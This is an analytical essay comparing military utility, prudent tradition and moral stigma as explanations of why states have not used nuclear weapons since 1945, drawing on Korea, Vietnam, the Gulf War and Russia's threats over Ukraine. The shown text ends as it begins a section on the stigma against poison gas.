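# Military utility and moral stigma as explanations of why weapons go unused, and what they predict for AI

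## Three explanations of why a weapon goes unused

States own some weapons that they rarely use. The United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, and no government has used a nuclear weapon in war since, although the world's arsenals held nearly 70,000 of them at their peak in the 1980s. Armies used poison gas on a large scale in the First World War but have used it in only a minority of wars since. Political scientists have offered three main explanations of this restraint. The weapons may have little battlefield value. They may carry a moral stigma that governments do not want to bear. Or governments may hold back out of prudence, because a first use would set a precedent and damage their reputation, until holding back becomes a tradition. The same question now arises about artificial intelligence (AI), because campaigners and some governments want to rule out certain military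 uses of it. AI is useful to far more actors, for far more purposes, than a nuclear warhead or a gas shell.

### The terms

The *military utility* of a weapon is how much more it helps achieve a military aim than the best available alternative would, leaving aside political and moral drawbacks. A nuclear bomb would certainly close an enemy airfield, but if two nights of ordinary bombing would also close it, the nuclear bomb has almost no military utility there.

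A *norm* is a shared expectation about what conduct is acceptable, whether or not a treaty states it. *Stigma* is moral disgrace that attaches to a weapon, or to a use of it, and falls on the user. Nuclear weapons are the standard example. Nina Tannenwald, the political scientist most closely associated with the stigma explanation, writes in *Stigmatizing the Bomb* that the world has come to regard them as "abhorrent and unacceptable weapons of mass destruction". A *taboo* is a stigma so strong that people rule out using the weapon without weighing the benefits.

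A *tradition of non-use* is weaker than a taboo. States keep up this habit of restraint out of self-interest, mainly because they fear setting a precedent and losing reputation. The economist Thomas Schelling described the nuclear tradition as "a jointly recognized expectation that they may not be used", even when states declare themselves ready to use nuclear weapons and would gain tactically by doing so.

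Scholars have not always distinguished taboo from tradition. In *Nuclear Taboo and War Initiation in Regional Conflicts*, Paul (1995) quoted the strict anthropological sense of "taboo", in which people neither reason about a taboo nor discuss it, but applied the word to nuclear weapons in what he called a figurative and loose sense. In *Taboo or tradition?*, Paul (2010) abandoned the term. He argued that taboos forbid talk of breaking them, whereas nuclear states write strategies that call for nuclear use in certain circumstances and have considered it in many crises. In his view, a more modest tradition restrains these states, and they can alter it if material and political circumstances press them to.

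Tannenwald (1999), in *The Nuclear Taboo*, had already conceded part of this. She associates a taboo with "absoluteness, unthinkingness, and taken-for-grantedness", and grants that the early norm against nuclear use had none of these qualities and acquired some of them only with time. Paul's point about war plans applies only to plans for first use, because Tannenwald is explaining only why states don't use nuclear weapons first. Such plans are hard to reconcile with a taboo in the strict sense, but plans to retaliate after a nuclear attack are no evidence against a taboo on striking first.

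*Non-use* means not employing a weapon in war. Tannenwald counts any dropping or launching of a nuclear weapon other than a test as use, so a state that only makes nuclear threats is still a non-user. Carol Atkinson, reviewing *The Nuclear Taboo* in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, objected that a stranger who opens his coat to show a gun gets his way without firing, and that in this sense states use nuclear weapons almost continually. Her point about power is fair, but it doesn't explain why states refrain from launching nuclear weapons even when their threats have failed.

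Non-use also differs from non-possession. Sweden and Switzerland once expected to acquire nuclear weapons but never did, so they had none to hold back in war. Non-use does not depend on law either. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that using nuclear weapons would generally be unlawful, but it could not reach a definite conclusion about use by a state whose survival is at stake. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which 122 states adopted in 2017, forbids use outright, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. Nuclear weapons have therefore long gone unused even though no outright ban binds the states that have them. States can also go on using a weapon after joining a treaty that forbids it.

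### Deterrence as the baseline

*Deterrence* is restraint out of fear that the opponent will retaliate, and it requires no moral premise. It is the usual explanation of nuclear non-use, so anyone proposing another has to show that it adds something. Tannenwald thinks deterrence is an incomplete explanation, but calls it a compelling account of why the United States and the Soviet Union did not use nuclear weapons on each other from about the late 1950s, once both could retaliate.

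Strategists distinguish deterrence by punishment, in which the defender threatens harm that would outweigh the attacker's gain, from deterrence by denial, in which the defender can prevent that gain. Troops who have good gas masks and are trained to use them deter a gas attack by denial. Denial makes the weapon less useful, so it overlaps with the low-utility explanation, and only punishment works through fear of retaliation.

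Deterrence does not easily explain restraint against enemies who cannot retaliate in kind. By 1995 Paul could count ten significant wars between a nuclear-armed state and a non-nuclear opponent, and the nuclear side used its weapons in none of them. In some of those wars an ally of the weaker side might have retaliated on its behalf, so deterrence could explain some of the restraint, but much of it needs another explanation. Paul proposes *self-deterrence*, in which a government holds back because it fears the consequences of its own act, such as damage to its reputation, even without any threat from the enemy.

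### A decision rule

The explanations are easier to compare as parts of one calculation. A government uses the weapon if

G > R + P + D

where G is the gain over the best alternative, that is, the weapon's military utility in the case at hand. R is the expected cost of retaliation: the chance of it multiplied by the damage it would do. P is the expected cost of precedent, the harm that would follow if other states took the use as licence to use the weapon themselves. D is the expected cost of disgrace. Part of D is material, as when an ally closes its bases or a trading partner imposes sanctions. The rest is the disgrace itself, which a government may mind even if nothing tangible follows from it.

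On the low-utility explanation, G is small or negative, and P and D hardly matter. On the tradition explanation, G may be large, but P and the material part of D are larger. On the stigma explanation, D in full is decisive.

The rule applies only to a government that is at war and has the weapon ready. Strategic Studies Quarterly lists five alternatives to the taboo as an explanation, which Tannenwald examines in the book that grew out of her article. The rule has terms for deterrence, fear of precedent and lack of military utility. The other two are shortages of weapons or organisation and the growing obsolescence of major war. In either case the government would never make the calculation, so apparent restraint may only reflect a lack of bombs or of a war to use them in.

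Under a taboo, a government does not make the comparison or ask for a study of it. Setting D to infinity only approximates this, because a government with a very large D still commissions studies and makes the comparison, and it might use the weapon if the alternative were its own destruction.

In this example with invented numbers, a government values destroying an underground command post at 100 points. Its special weapon has a 90% chance of success, which is worth 90 points. Using it would require the government to pull back its own troops, which subtracts 5 points and leaves 85. A conventional raid has the same chance of success and needs no withdrawal, so it is worth 90. G is therefore 85 − 90 = −5.

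The enemy doesn't have the weapon, but the enemy's patron does. The government puts the chance of a reprisal at 1 in 100 and the damage at 1,000 points, so R = 10. It sees a 1-in-20 chance that its example will lead someone to use the weapon against it later, at a loss of 400 points, so P = 20. It sets D at 30, with 10 points for the bases that an ally would close and 20 for the disgrace. R, P and D add up to 60 points.

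As the enemy digs deeper, G rises because the conventional raid becomes less effective while the special weapon works as well as before.

| Chance that the conventional raid succeeds | G | Low utility and deterrence only (use above 10) | Prudent tradition (use above 40) | Stigma as a cost (use above 60) | Taboo (no threshold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | −5 | no use | no use | no use | no use |
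| 60% | 25 | use | no use | no use | no use |
| 35% | 50 | use | use | no use | no use |
| 0% | 85 | use | use | use | no use |

If only utility and fear of reprisal hold the government back, it fires soon after the conventional raid becomes unreliable. A prudent government waits longer, because it also counts the precedent and the lost bases. A government that also counts the 20 points of disgrace waits longer still, but it too fires by the time the gain reaches 85. The enemy's digging makes no difference only if the government is under a taboo.

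The order of the two middle columns depends on the numbers chosen. If the government had weighed its fear of precedent at 40 points instead of 20, the merely prudent threshold would also be 60. An observer who sees the weapon unused at a gain of 50 cannot tell whether the government counted 20 points for disgrace or 20 extra points for precedent.

Suppose, though, that the government could use the weapon in complete secrecy, so that its use would set no precedent, anger no ally and lead no patron to retaliate. A government that cared only about such consequences would use it for any positive gain, but one whose leaders themselves thought the weapon abominable might still refuse. Tannenwald draws the same distinction between a norm that works instrumentally, because decision-makers want to avoid the consequences of other people's disapproval, and one that works substantively, because they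 share the norm.

### Why non-use alone settles little

Every explanation gives the same answer in the top row of the table, and real cases often look like that row. In the book version of *The Nuclear Taboo*, Tannenwald concedes that the causes of "non-events" are notoriously hard to pin down. The non-use of nuclear weapons during the Cold War also coincided with much else, including the absence of any conventional war between the major powers. If those powers had fought each other without using nuclear weapons, we could be more confident that they were avoiding nuclear weapons in particular rather than war in general.

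A harder problem is that the terms of the rule affect one another. Stigma adds to D, but over time it can also shrink G. A government that expects disgrace if it uses a weapon will spend its money on substitutes, and twenty years later the substitutes are good enough that the weapon has little military use. A historian who then finds generals calling the weapon useless will record a practical reason, even though stigma led to the search for substitutes. Tannenwald makes this argument about the American search for conventional alternatives to nuclear weapons, and she admits that a purely material account predicts the same search. She adds that a taboo on one class of weapons may shield others from criticism. If so, the substitutes become politically easier to use as well as technically better.

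A weapon's lack of utility can also contribute to its stigma. It is easy to condemn a weapon one never expected to need, so stigma may attach to weapons that armies had already decided were not useful. Public opinion is similarly hard to assign to one explanation. A politician who opposes a weapon for fear of losing votes is making a practical calculation, but the voters may be expressing moral horror.

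Tannenwald sees it as an advantage that her explanation allows for material interests, while the materialist explanation does not allow for norms. This advantage is weaker than it sounds, because an explanation with an additional factor will always fit the record at least as well as the same explanation without it. Her better argument is that the archives contain evidence that a purely material explanation would not predict.

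### Four tests

If non-use alone cannot distinguish the explanations, we have to look for cases where their predictions differ. Four questions distinguish them reasonably well.

1. What happens when the weapon is useful and the enemy cannot retaliate?
2. What reasons did decision-makers give in private?
3. What happens when the weapon's utility changes?
4. Do those with no use for the weapon condemn it more readily than those who need it?

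In the question about a helpless enemy, R is near zero and G is positive. If the government still holds back, neither deterrence nor low utility is enough to explain it, though precedent and disgrace both remain possible explanations. Tannenwald therefore chose only cases in which American leaders could have used nuclear weapons without fear of a nuclear reply. The test is weakest in deciding whether a weapon would have been useful, because officers often disagree about what it would achieve, and a historian who wants to find moral restraint can always side with those who expected it to work. The fair measure of usefulness is what the government's own advisers told it at the time.

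Officials' private reasons are better evidence than their public ones, because a government that held back for lack of bombs has a strong incentive to claim moral scruples. In confidential records, a material explanation predicts discussion of escalation, stockpiles, targets and alternatives. A taboo explanation predicts what Tannenwald calls "taboo talk", which ranges from complaints that world opinion would not tolerate using the weapon to plain statements that using it is wrong and that we do not do such things. The complaints are especially good evidence of a real obstacle when they come from officials who wanted to use the weapon, since those officials had no motive to invent one. But the officials who complained did not necessarily share the belief behind the obstacle.

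Such records usually support more than one explanation. *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (Pauly 2018) examines the declassified files of wargames that senior American officials played during the Cold War. The players declined to launch partly to avoid nuclear retaliation (deterrence), but also because they worried about their reputations (tradition) or thought that conventional weapons would be more effective (low utility). Missing records are also ambiguous, because officials might not mention a weapon if they all took a taboo for granted or if none of them thought the weapon worth discussing. Tannenwald suggests looking at who bears the burden of proof. If advocates of use have to justify themselves and opponents do not, a norm is probably influencing the decision, although advocates of a weapon with a long record of being useless would also have to justify themselves.

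The digging enemy in the example corresponds most closely to a change in utility. The most informative cases are those where G rises while opinion about the weapon stays about the same, because the three explanations then make different predictions. Low utility predicts that the weapon will be used, a tradition predicts use only once G passes some point, and a taboo predicts no response. A fall in utility is less informative because all three explanations are compatible with armies dropping a weapon that has stopped working.

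Asking who condemns the weapon helps show where the stigma comes from. If condemnation comes mostly from states that would never use the weapon, and fades among those that come to need it, then the stigma follows utility and cannot be an independent reason for non-use. However, Tannenwald observes that the norm against nuclear use serves small non-nuclear states best, since they have no other protection against a nuclear attack, while the nuclear powers can fall back on deterrence. She also points out that peace movements helped the norm grow despite long-standing American resistance. A norm that suits weak states can therefore still constrain strong ones. The test is whether states that need the weapon ever give it up, or suffer consequences for keeping it.

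The low-utility explanation is weakened if a government declined to use a weapon even though its own advisers reported that it would do the job better than anything else and the enemy could not retaliate. More than one such case would weaken it further. The same evidence would weaken the deterrence explanation less, since it would show only that fear of retaliation does not explain every case of non-use.

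A refusal that prudence can't explain would be strong evidence against a prudent tradition. Leaders might have rejected the weapon even though they expected its use to set no precedent and do no harm to their standing, or said in private, where they had nothing to gain by it, that they rejected it because using it was wrong. Restraint in the first crises, before anyone had formed a habit, is evidence against habit as the cause but not against fear of setting a precedent, which doesn't depend on past restraint.

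The stigma explanation would look doubtful if governments used the weapon whenever its utility rose, if their private papers contained only practical objections, and if the users suffered little for it afterwards. A single use would not refute it, because Tannenwald claims only that norms make some actions more or less probable. How much the user suffered and whether others followed also matter. A strict taboo is the easiest to refute. It would take only one serious study in which a government weighs a first use and rejects it because the drawbacks outweigh the benefits, even if disgrace is among those drawbacks.

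## Nuclear weapons since 1945

In August 1945 hardly anyone in the American government thought of the atomic bomb as forbidden. American bombers had already burned much of Tokyo, and most officials who knew about the bomb assumed that the United States would drop it as soon as it was ready. In a poll soon after the war, about 86% of Americans approved of its use. As late as 1956 Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, predicted that the world would accept the use of nuclear weapons as soon as people could get hold of them. That has not happened, and Nina Tannenwald and T. V. Paul disagree about why.

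### How a taboo could have formed

Tannenwald begins with decisions that set nuclear weapons apart from ordinary weapons. President Harry Truman stopped further atomic bombing the day after Nagasaki, telling his cabinet that the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible. In 1946 he gave custody of the bombs to a civilian commission instead of the armed forces. In its first resolution, in January 1946, the United Nations General Assembly called for the elimination of atomic weapons, and in 1948 a UN commission defined "weapons of mass destruction" to include them along with lethal chemical and biological weapons. American officials had already worried about that association, and the War Department had played down radiation sickness in Japan, apparently because it invited comparison with poison gas.

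The Soviet Union, which was behind in the arms race, kept proposing a ban on nuclear weapons. In 1950 the communist-led World Peace Council started a petition against the bomb that quickly collected 500 million signatures. Washington regarded these efforts as propaganda, and much of it was, but it appealed to people who had no interest in helping Moscow. Both superpowers then felt obliged to attend disarmament talks for the sake of appearances, which gave opponents of the bomb a permanent forum. Each crisis that passed without a nuclear strike, even if only because bombs were scarce, also made non-use look more like an obligation. On this account, restraint that began for practical reasons can turn into a moral rule.

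Tannenwald argues that the rule against using nuclear weapons gives leaders a reason not to use them and also changes the categories leaders think in and their idea of what a civilised country does, so that some options never come up for discussion. An officer who already regards the bomb as a last resort may find fewer good targets for it.

### Prudence without a taboo

Thomas Schelling's explanation relies less on morality. Two sides that want to limit a war need a limit that both can recognise without negotiating it. "No nuclear weapons" is such a limit, whereas "only small nuclear weapons" or "only against ships" leaves room for argument about what is small and what comes next. President Eisenhower's secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, complained that the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons was false. Schelling answered that it was real because people believed in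 it. Tannenwald accepts that the distinction is useful but points out that it did not exist in 1945. At the time, military men judged a weapon by how an army used it, and someone had to persuade the world to treat nuclear weapons as a separate category however they were used.

In *Taboo or tradition?*, Paul argues that the effects of a nuclear attack are so horrendous that a state that launched one would damage its reputation. Fear of that damage leads to self-deterrence, which over time becomes a tradition. He argues that this tradition only partly explains the absence of nuclear attacks on non-nuclear states.

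He published this as a criticism of Tannenwald's book, though he praised its case studies. In 2005 Tannenwald had already addressed his objection about states' plans for nuclear use. She conceded that the nuclear prohibition, unlike the Hindu prohibition on eating beef, lets some countries own the forbidden thing and openly prepare to use it. She still called it a taboo because leaders had used the word since the early 1950s, and because people who believe in a taboo act on that belief.

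That argument supports the word "taboo" but does less to rebut Paul's more practical claim that the restraint can give way. He thought the United States, Russia, Britain and France were already weakening it by widening the conditions for nuclear use to include prevention and pre-emption against "rogue" states and terrorists. We can judge between the two views by looking at what governments did when the pressure to use nuclear weapons was high.

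### Korea

Chinese troops entered the Korean War in late 1950, and the American-led forces faced defeat. The Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb the year before but had little ability to threaten the United States. The Joint Chiefs nevertheless advised against using atomic weapons. They had too few bombs to use any in Asia when they might need them in Europe, they saw few useful targets in Korea, and they feared that an indecisive strike would make the bomb less frightening everywhere else.

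Others disagreed about the targets. In March 1951 a Johns Hopkins University research group working with the Far East Command reported many "large targets of opportunity" but thought American forces weren't ready to hit them. Almost no troops had trained for nuclear war on the battlefield, and the only available bombers would have had to fly from Japan or Okinawa. An exercise that autumn confirmed how hard it was to locate massed enemy troops in time. Tannenwald notes that people's views on targets matched their views on using the bomb. Hardly anyone said that Korea had many good targets but that the United States shouldn't bomb them. She suspects that reluctance came first, since Truman's distaste for the bomb had slowed planning before the war. Scarcity is a competing explanation, because the United States had only about 250 bombs in 1949.

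A large dam on the Yalu River was a less ambiguous target. General Hoyt Vandenberg, the air force chief of staff, flew over it and dropped the biggest conventional bomb in the American arsenal, which left only a small scar. He reported that only a nuclear weapon would destroy the dam, and Truman refused. This is the closest the Korean War came to a leader rejecting a weapon that his own adviser said was the only one that would work. But the Yalu is China's border, so an attack risked a wider war. In 1952, American aircraft also bombed the river's hydroelectric plants with conventional weapons.

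Officials gave political and moral reasons for not using the bomb, as well as military ones. In November 1950 a State Department officer warned that even if atomic and conventional bombing had the same results, the world would react very differently, because it saw the atomic bomb as "a peculiar monster conceived by American cunning". Later that month Truman told reporters that the bomb was under active consideration and that field commanders would decide on its use. *Containing the Atom* (Pauly 2010) notes that this was untrue, but Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, flew to Washington to plead against using the bomb. Truman later recalled that he could not bring himself to order the slaughter of 25 million people. Dean Rusk, then a senior State Department official, said that Americans would have worn "the mark of Cain" for generations if they had used it.

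Such recollections flatter the people who offer them, and they don't fit well with what Truman's government did in April 1951. It gave General Matthew Ridgway, the new commander in Korea, authority for a first use of atomic weapons in response to a major Chinese air attack from outside Korea.

When Eisenhower took office in January 1953, the United States had more than a thousand nuclear weapons, and he wanted to treat them like any other weapon. His National Security Council discussed using them in Korea seven times that spring. In March he agreed with Dulles that "somehow or other the tabu" had to go, but Dulles admitted that world opinion ruled out using an atomic bomb for the time being. Both men disliked this restraint and were speaking in secret, so their complaints are good evidence that it existed.

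In May, however, the same council approved a plan to attack China if peace talks failed. The Joint Chiefs, still doubtful about atomic weapons inside Korea, thought using them outside Korea would be "highly advantageous". The plan was to use mustard gas to drive Chinese soldiers out of their dug-in positions and then hit them with atomic weapons. It would have taken effect the following year, but China accepted terms within weeks.

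Tannenwald credits the emerging taboo with preventing a casual resort to the bomb and so giving the talks more time. That may be right, but a government that approves a plan for first use is not under a taboo in the strict sense. Eisenhower seems to have held back because of consequences that he was preparing to accept. The record does not fit Paul's account perfectly either. Officials worried a great deal about allies and Asian opinion, which fits his point about reputation, but Tannenwald finds little evidence that they worried about showing other countries that nuclear weapons were usable.

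### Vietnam and the JASON study

In the spring of 1966, the physicist Freeman Dyson heard a high-ranking Pentagon official say it might be a good idea to "toss in a nuke from time to ..." in Vietnam. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A Bad Idea in Vietnam, an Even Worse Idea Today*, the remark so appalled Dyson and three colleagues that they decided to study what nuclear weapons would do there. All four belonged to JASON, a group of scientists who advised the Pentagon.

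*Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia*, a secret report by Dyson, Gomer and colleagues (1967), considered only attacks on military targets in the theatre of war and deliberately left out moral judgements. Earlier war games had estimated about 100 enemy casualties per nuclear strike, but only against troops massed for battle, and the real enemy moved in small groups under forest cover. In one American exercise, an aircraft searching at 180 knots for infantry companies, artillery batteries and trucks found no targets in eight sorties. A slower plane found 31% of its targets. More explosive power would not have helped, because the difficulty was knowing where to aim.

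The 1967 study "Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia" concluded that nuclear weapons could block jungle supply trails by knocking down trees. By its rough guess, one man could clear ten feet of trail a day. At that rate 50,000 men would clear about 95 miles a day and could reopen a substantial part of the network within a month or two. Further strikes would then achieve little, because the trees would already be down and their trunks would shelter people from the blast. For bombing supply routes in North Vietnam, one nuclear weapon was equivalent to about 12 conventional sorties, so an all-nuclear version of the existing air campaign would have needed some 3,000 weapons a year.

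Some targets in North Vietnam suited nuclear weapons. Ten of its 14 airfields were still working, and nuclear strikes would quickly have closed them all. Bridges and missile sites were also good targets, though a new guided missile with a conventional warhead looked almost as effective against bridges.

The scientists then considered the 14 American bases, which contained about 70 crowded target areas. Guerrillas could approach nearly all of them on foot. If they got 100 ten-kiloton weapons from the Soviet Union or China and delivered them all at once, they would essentially annihilate American fighting power in Vietnam. An attack with a handful of weapons was more likely and would still cause very heavy losses. Dyson and colleagues concluded that nuclear weapons offered no decisive advantage even if only the United States used them, and that an enemy reply would make matters much worse.

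Two brief later chapters, on insurgents elsewhere and on political consequences, add concerns about precedent and reputation, as excerpts in the Nautilus Institute's *Key Quotes from Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia* show. The chapters predict that if the United States used tactical nuclear weapons, insurgents all over the world would try to get them, nearly all of Asia would condemn the United States, and Japan might abrogate its treaty obligations. The report therefore supports low utility, fear of reprisal and prudence as explanations for non-use. It could not have supported the moral explanation, because its analysis excluded morality, even though it was written out of horror.

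That motive is a reason for some caution, since so much depended on rough estimates that the four men themselves called tentative. The Nautilus Institute's *Tactical Nuclear Weapons in 1966* adds that they considered mostly air-dropped bombs and seem to have left out nuclear artillery and demolition charges.

Some officials were more optimistic about the military results. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, later wrote that low-yield weapons could have hit ports, bridges and airfields decisively, quite possibly with fewer deaths than the Vietnam War actually caused. In 1964 the Joint Chiefs judged that nuclear attacks would be far more likely than conventional ones to stop a Chinese offensive. Bundy also recalled that fear of Soviet or Chinese nuclear retaliation had little to do with the decision not to use nuclear weapons, although fear of a wider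 war with China did matter. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, insisted in 1997 that using them was "neither militarily desirable nor morally acceptable" and that world opinion had not mattered at all, though Tannenwald finds the claim about world opinion implausible.

A 1965 episode provides better evidence than McNamara's memory. Samuel Cohen, a weapons physicist at the RAND Corporation, described to State Department planners some hypothetical weapons that would use a nuclear explosion to launch metal projectiles or conventional explosives. One would have had only conventional effects on the target. The planners unanimously opposed the weapons, even when the nuclear explosion would have taken place in the United States. They were evidently not objecting to the damage. A follower of Schelling could reply that a rule against nuclear explosions in war is clear only if it has no exceptions,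 so a prudent official would also refuse. Cohen's story shows that the planners allowed no exceptions, but not whether they did so from moral conviction or strategic calculation.

The restraint also extended to planning. When North Vietnamese forces besieged the marines at Khe Sanh in early 1968, General William Westmoreland set up a secret group to examine nuclear options, and Washington closed it down for fear of a leak. But the four JASON scientists had completed their short study under a Pentagon contract the year before, so it was evidently possible to study the use of nuclear weapons in Vietnam, at least for outside advisers who concluded against it.

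By most accounts, President Nixon had no such scruples. In 1969 his staff drew up Operation Duck Hook, a plan for massive attacks on North Vietnam, and a separate secret study looked at tactical nuclear strikes on its rail links with China. Nixon cancelled Duck Hook after huge anti-war protests that October. Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, later denied that the government had ever considered nuclear use in a concrete crisis, but Tannenwald thinks that is an overstatement. She sees little reason to think that Nixon would have held back if he could have used the weapons in secret, which would mean that other people's disapproval stopped him, rather than his own.

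### The Gulf War

In 1991, Iraq had the world's fourth-largest conventional army and no nuclear weapons. Relying partly on press reports from the time, Tannenwald considers the desert favourable ground for small nuclear weapons, which could have struck massed troops far from civilians or destroyed bunkers more easily than ordinary bombs. American commanders believed conventional forces would be enough, and they were right, so the war is a weak test of any explanation except low utility.

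A decision from December 1990 is more informative. President George H. W. Bush decided that the United States would not answer even an Iraqi chemical attack with nuclear or chemical weapons. His government kept the decision secret and continued to hint at nuclear retaliation, while ships in the Gulf carried nearly a thousand American and allied nuclear weapons. Officials gave different reasons for holding back. General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told the defence secretary that they were not going to "let that genie loose", which sounds like fear of setting a precedent. An army planner said that the United States would lose the moral high ground, and many officials feared for the coalition. The only reason that resembles a taboo came from John Sununu, the White House chief of staff, who reportedly said that "we just don't do things like that".

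The reaction to the coalition's bombing of Iraq suggests that the stigma attaches to the kind of weapon more than to the number of dead. The coalition wrecked Iraq's electricity and water systems, and large numbers of civilians died from disease and lack of clean water. It also used fuel-air explosives, whose blast military officials compared to that of a small nuclear weapon. Neither provoked the kind of reaction that talk of a nuclear strike did.

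### How much low utility explains

The low-utility explanation fits most of this history. Armies in Korea and Vietnam scattered and hid, and a more powerful bomb would not have made them easier to find. Conventional bombs could usually destroy fixed targets. American troops and their allies were also close by. Dyson and colleagues expected nuclear attacks on enemy tunnels to send fallout over Saigon or Cambodia, depending on the wind. Fallout heavy enough to stop soldiers from walking across a strip of land would have endangered anyone living within 200 miles of it. American forces in Vietnam were also better nuclear targets than the enemy's.

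This view has become more common over time. Wilson (2018), in *Strengthening Nonproliferation*, writes that almost seventy years of non-use have raised doubts about the military value of nuclear weapons. But if the doubts came from non-use, they cannot explain how it began. Many officers in the 1950s thought the weapons were extremely useful and expected to use them.

Planners saw a real use for nuclear weapons against the Yalu dam, bases and troops in China, a Chinese offensive in Southeast Asia, and North Vietnam's airfields, and these cases are hard to explain by low utility. In two of them no president had to refuse, because the Chinese offensive never came and the Korean armistice arrived before the plan to attack China could take effect. That leaves the dam and the airfields. Nuclear strikes on the airfields would have worked, but closing ten airfields would hardly have ended the war,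 and a government compares weapons by what they add to the whole campaign. The dam is still a fairly good counterexample, though its position on the Chinese border weakens it.

So low military utility and fear of a wider war explain most of the decisions, but they explain what people said much less well. If the bomb had merely been a poor weapon, Eisenhower and Dulles would not have complained about a "tabu" in the spring of 1953, and the State Department's planners would have asked Cohen how well his devices worked.

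### Precise, low-yield weapons

A nuclear weapon that killed few bystanders would weaken several of these reasons for restraint. In *Nuclear Shibboleths*, Goddard and Larkin (2025) use the example of such weapons to show a problem with sorting explanations of non-use into "rational" and "normative", which is that each label covers mechanisms that can have opposite effects. Much recent research, including most experiments on public opinion, sorts explanations this way.

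Their main example on the rational side is deterrence, but calling it "rational" hides a disagreement about how it works. Some strategists think the sheer damage of retaliation deters, while others think what matters is whether the enemy believes retaliation will come. The decision rule for using a weapon includes both factors in R, which is the chance of reprisal multiplied by its damage. Suppose a state can retaliate only with huge weapons that do 1,000 points of damage, and its enemy puts the chance of this at 1 in 100. Then R is 10. If the state acquires small, precise weapons that do 100 points of damage, R stays at 10 only if the enemy now puts the chance at 1 in 10. The smaller weapons deter better if the enemy thinks retaliation is more likely than that, and worse if it thinks retaliation is less likely.

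A taboo on all nuclear weapons differs from the rule against killing civilians. Goddard and Larkin also think researchers have neglected *contestation*, the continuing argument in which people reinterpret norms and set one against another.

| What restrains leaders | Likely effect of precise, low-yield weapons |
|---|---|
| Damage from retaliation | Use more likely, because leaders expect a smaller reprisal |
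| Belief that retaliation will come | Use less likely, because threats are easier to believe |
| Taboo on every nuclear weapon | Little change |
| Rule against killing civilians | Use more likely, because the objection weakens |
| Outcome of arguments over norms | Open |

Precise, low-yield nuclear weapons exist. The American B61-12 bomb has selectable yields from 0.3 to 50 kilotons, and half of the bombs may land within five metres of the target. For the Minuteman III missile, which has a yield of 300 kilotons, that distance is 120 to 200 metres. Goddard and Larkin cite Keir Lieber and Daryl Press's estimate that attacking China's missile silos with Minutemen would kill three to four million people, and that precise weapons might reduce this to as few as 700. Goddard and Larkin add that any nuclear weapon would still cause mass death in a crowded city, and that radiation and fire are hard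 to predict anywhere.

Those who contest the taboo could also use campaigners' own words against them. Campaigners for a ban often condemn nuclear weapons as indiscriminate, and an advocate of precise weapons can reply that campaigners should then welcome more discriminate ones. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter made much the same argument in reply to America's Catholic bishops in the 1980s. Dawn quoted Steven Weinberg, one of the four JASON scientists, as saying that talk of using low-yield weapons against underground facilities was a sign that the taboo was weakening.

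The military case for these weapons is narrower than the table may suggest. The main obstacle in Vietnam was finding the enemy, and more accurate weapons would not have solved that. Dyson and colleagues considered a bomb, then in development, that would burrow into the ground and release almost no fallout, but found that it too would require accurate locations for the tunnels. Conventional weapons have also become more precise, so these nuclear weapons may offer little advantage over the best alternative except against deeply buried targets. The reaction to Cohen's proposals suggests that in 1965, at least, officials did not care how discriminating a nuclear weapon was.

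### Russia's threats over Ukraine

Nearly all the evidence so far is about the United States. Tannenwald grants that an open democracy may be an easy case for moral restraint, and that a full demonstration must include governments less exposed to public protest. Russia's war on Ukraine is a case involving such a government. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, and since the 2022 invasion President Vladimir Putin has repeatedly invoked Russia's to discourage American and European support for Ukraine. He has said that Russia would use them to protect the existence of the Russian state.

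Russia has not used nuclear weapons. In H-Diplo|RJISSF's *Policy Roundtable III-3* (2024), a collection of scholarly essays, Amy Nelson of the Brookings Institution emphasized "not yet". Defense Priorities, a think tank, is calmer, arguing that mutual vulnerability, fear of uncontrolled escalation and a tradition of non-use still hold despite loud threats.

The threats are evidence against the version of the taboo in which using nuclear weapons is unthinkable, because a leader who wants other governments to believe he might use them cannot treat their use that way, at least in public. The threats are weaker evidence against Paul's tradition of non-use, which allows for threats and for states that consider breaking it. In 2010 he had named Russia among the countries that were loosening their conditions for use.

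Russia's restraint is harder to interpret. Ukraine cannot retaliate in kind, but the United States, Britain and France all support it, so Russia faces some deterrence, which was nearly absent in Korea. A nuclear strike on a spread-out army close to Russian troops might also achieve little, and Russia could lose the goodwill of the large countries that still trade with it. A reviewer for ISSF, a forum on security studies, makes the general point that any one of several causes may be enough to prevent nuclear use, and that none of them is necessary. When three or four are present together, the outcome would be the same without any one of them, so further non-use cannot show which of them mattered. The American archives help only because officials argued about the bomb in private and their successors released the minutes. Similarly useful evidence for Russia would be a record of a meeting at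 which the generals told Putin that a nuclear strike would work and that the West would not respond, including his reply.

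## Chemical weapons from the First World War to Syria and Ukraine

Unlike nuclear weapons, poison gas has been used repeatedly since the First World War, so we can compare wars in which governments held it back with wars in which they used it, and ask how the enemies differed.

### How gas acquired its stigma

Richard Price, a political scientist at the University of British Columbia, traces the stigma against chemical weapons to the 1899 Hague conference, where delegates promised not to use shells that spread "asphyxiating or deleterious gases". Price (2013) writes in *The World's Red Line* that the delegates were eager to agree on something and found it easy to give up a weapon that nobody yet had. The American delegation rejected the ban, and one of its members complained of a tendency to "attach odium" to that position. In *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo*, Price (1995) treats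 the complaint as an early sign of a norm.

The declaration did not prevent gas warfare. German troops released chlorine from cylinders at Ypres, in Belgium, in April 1915, and Germany defended this as no crueller than tearing soldiers apart with artillery. The German officer Rudolf Binding predicted in his diary that the world would rage at first "and then imitate us" (quoted in NDU Press, 2020), and Germany's enemies soon used gas too.

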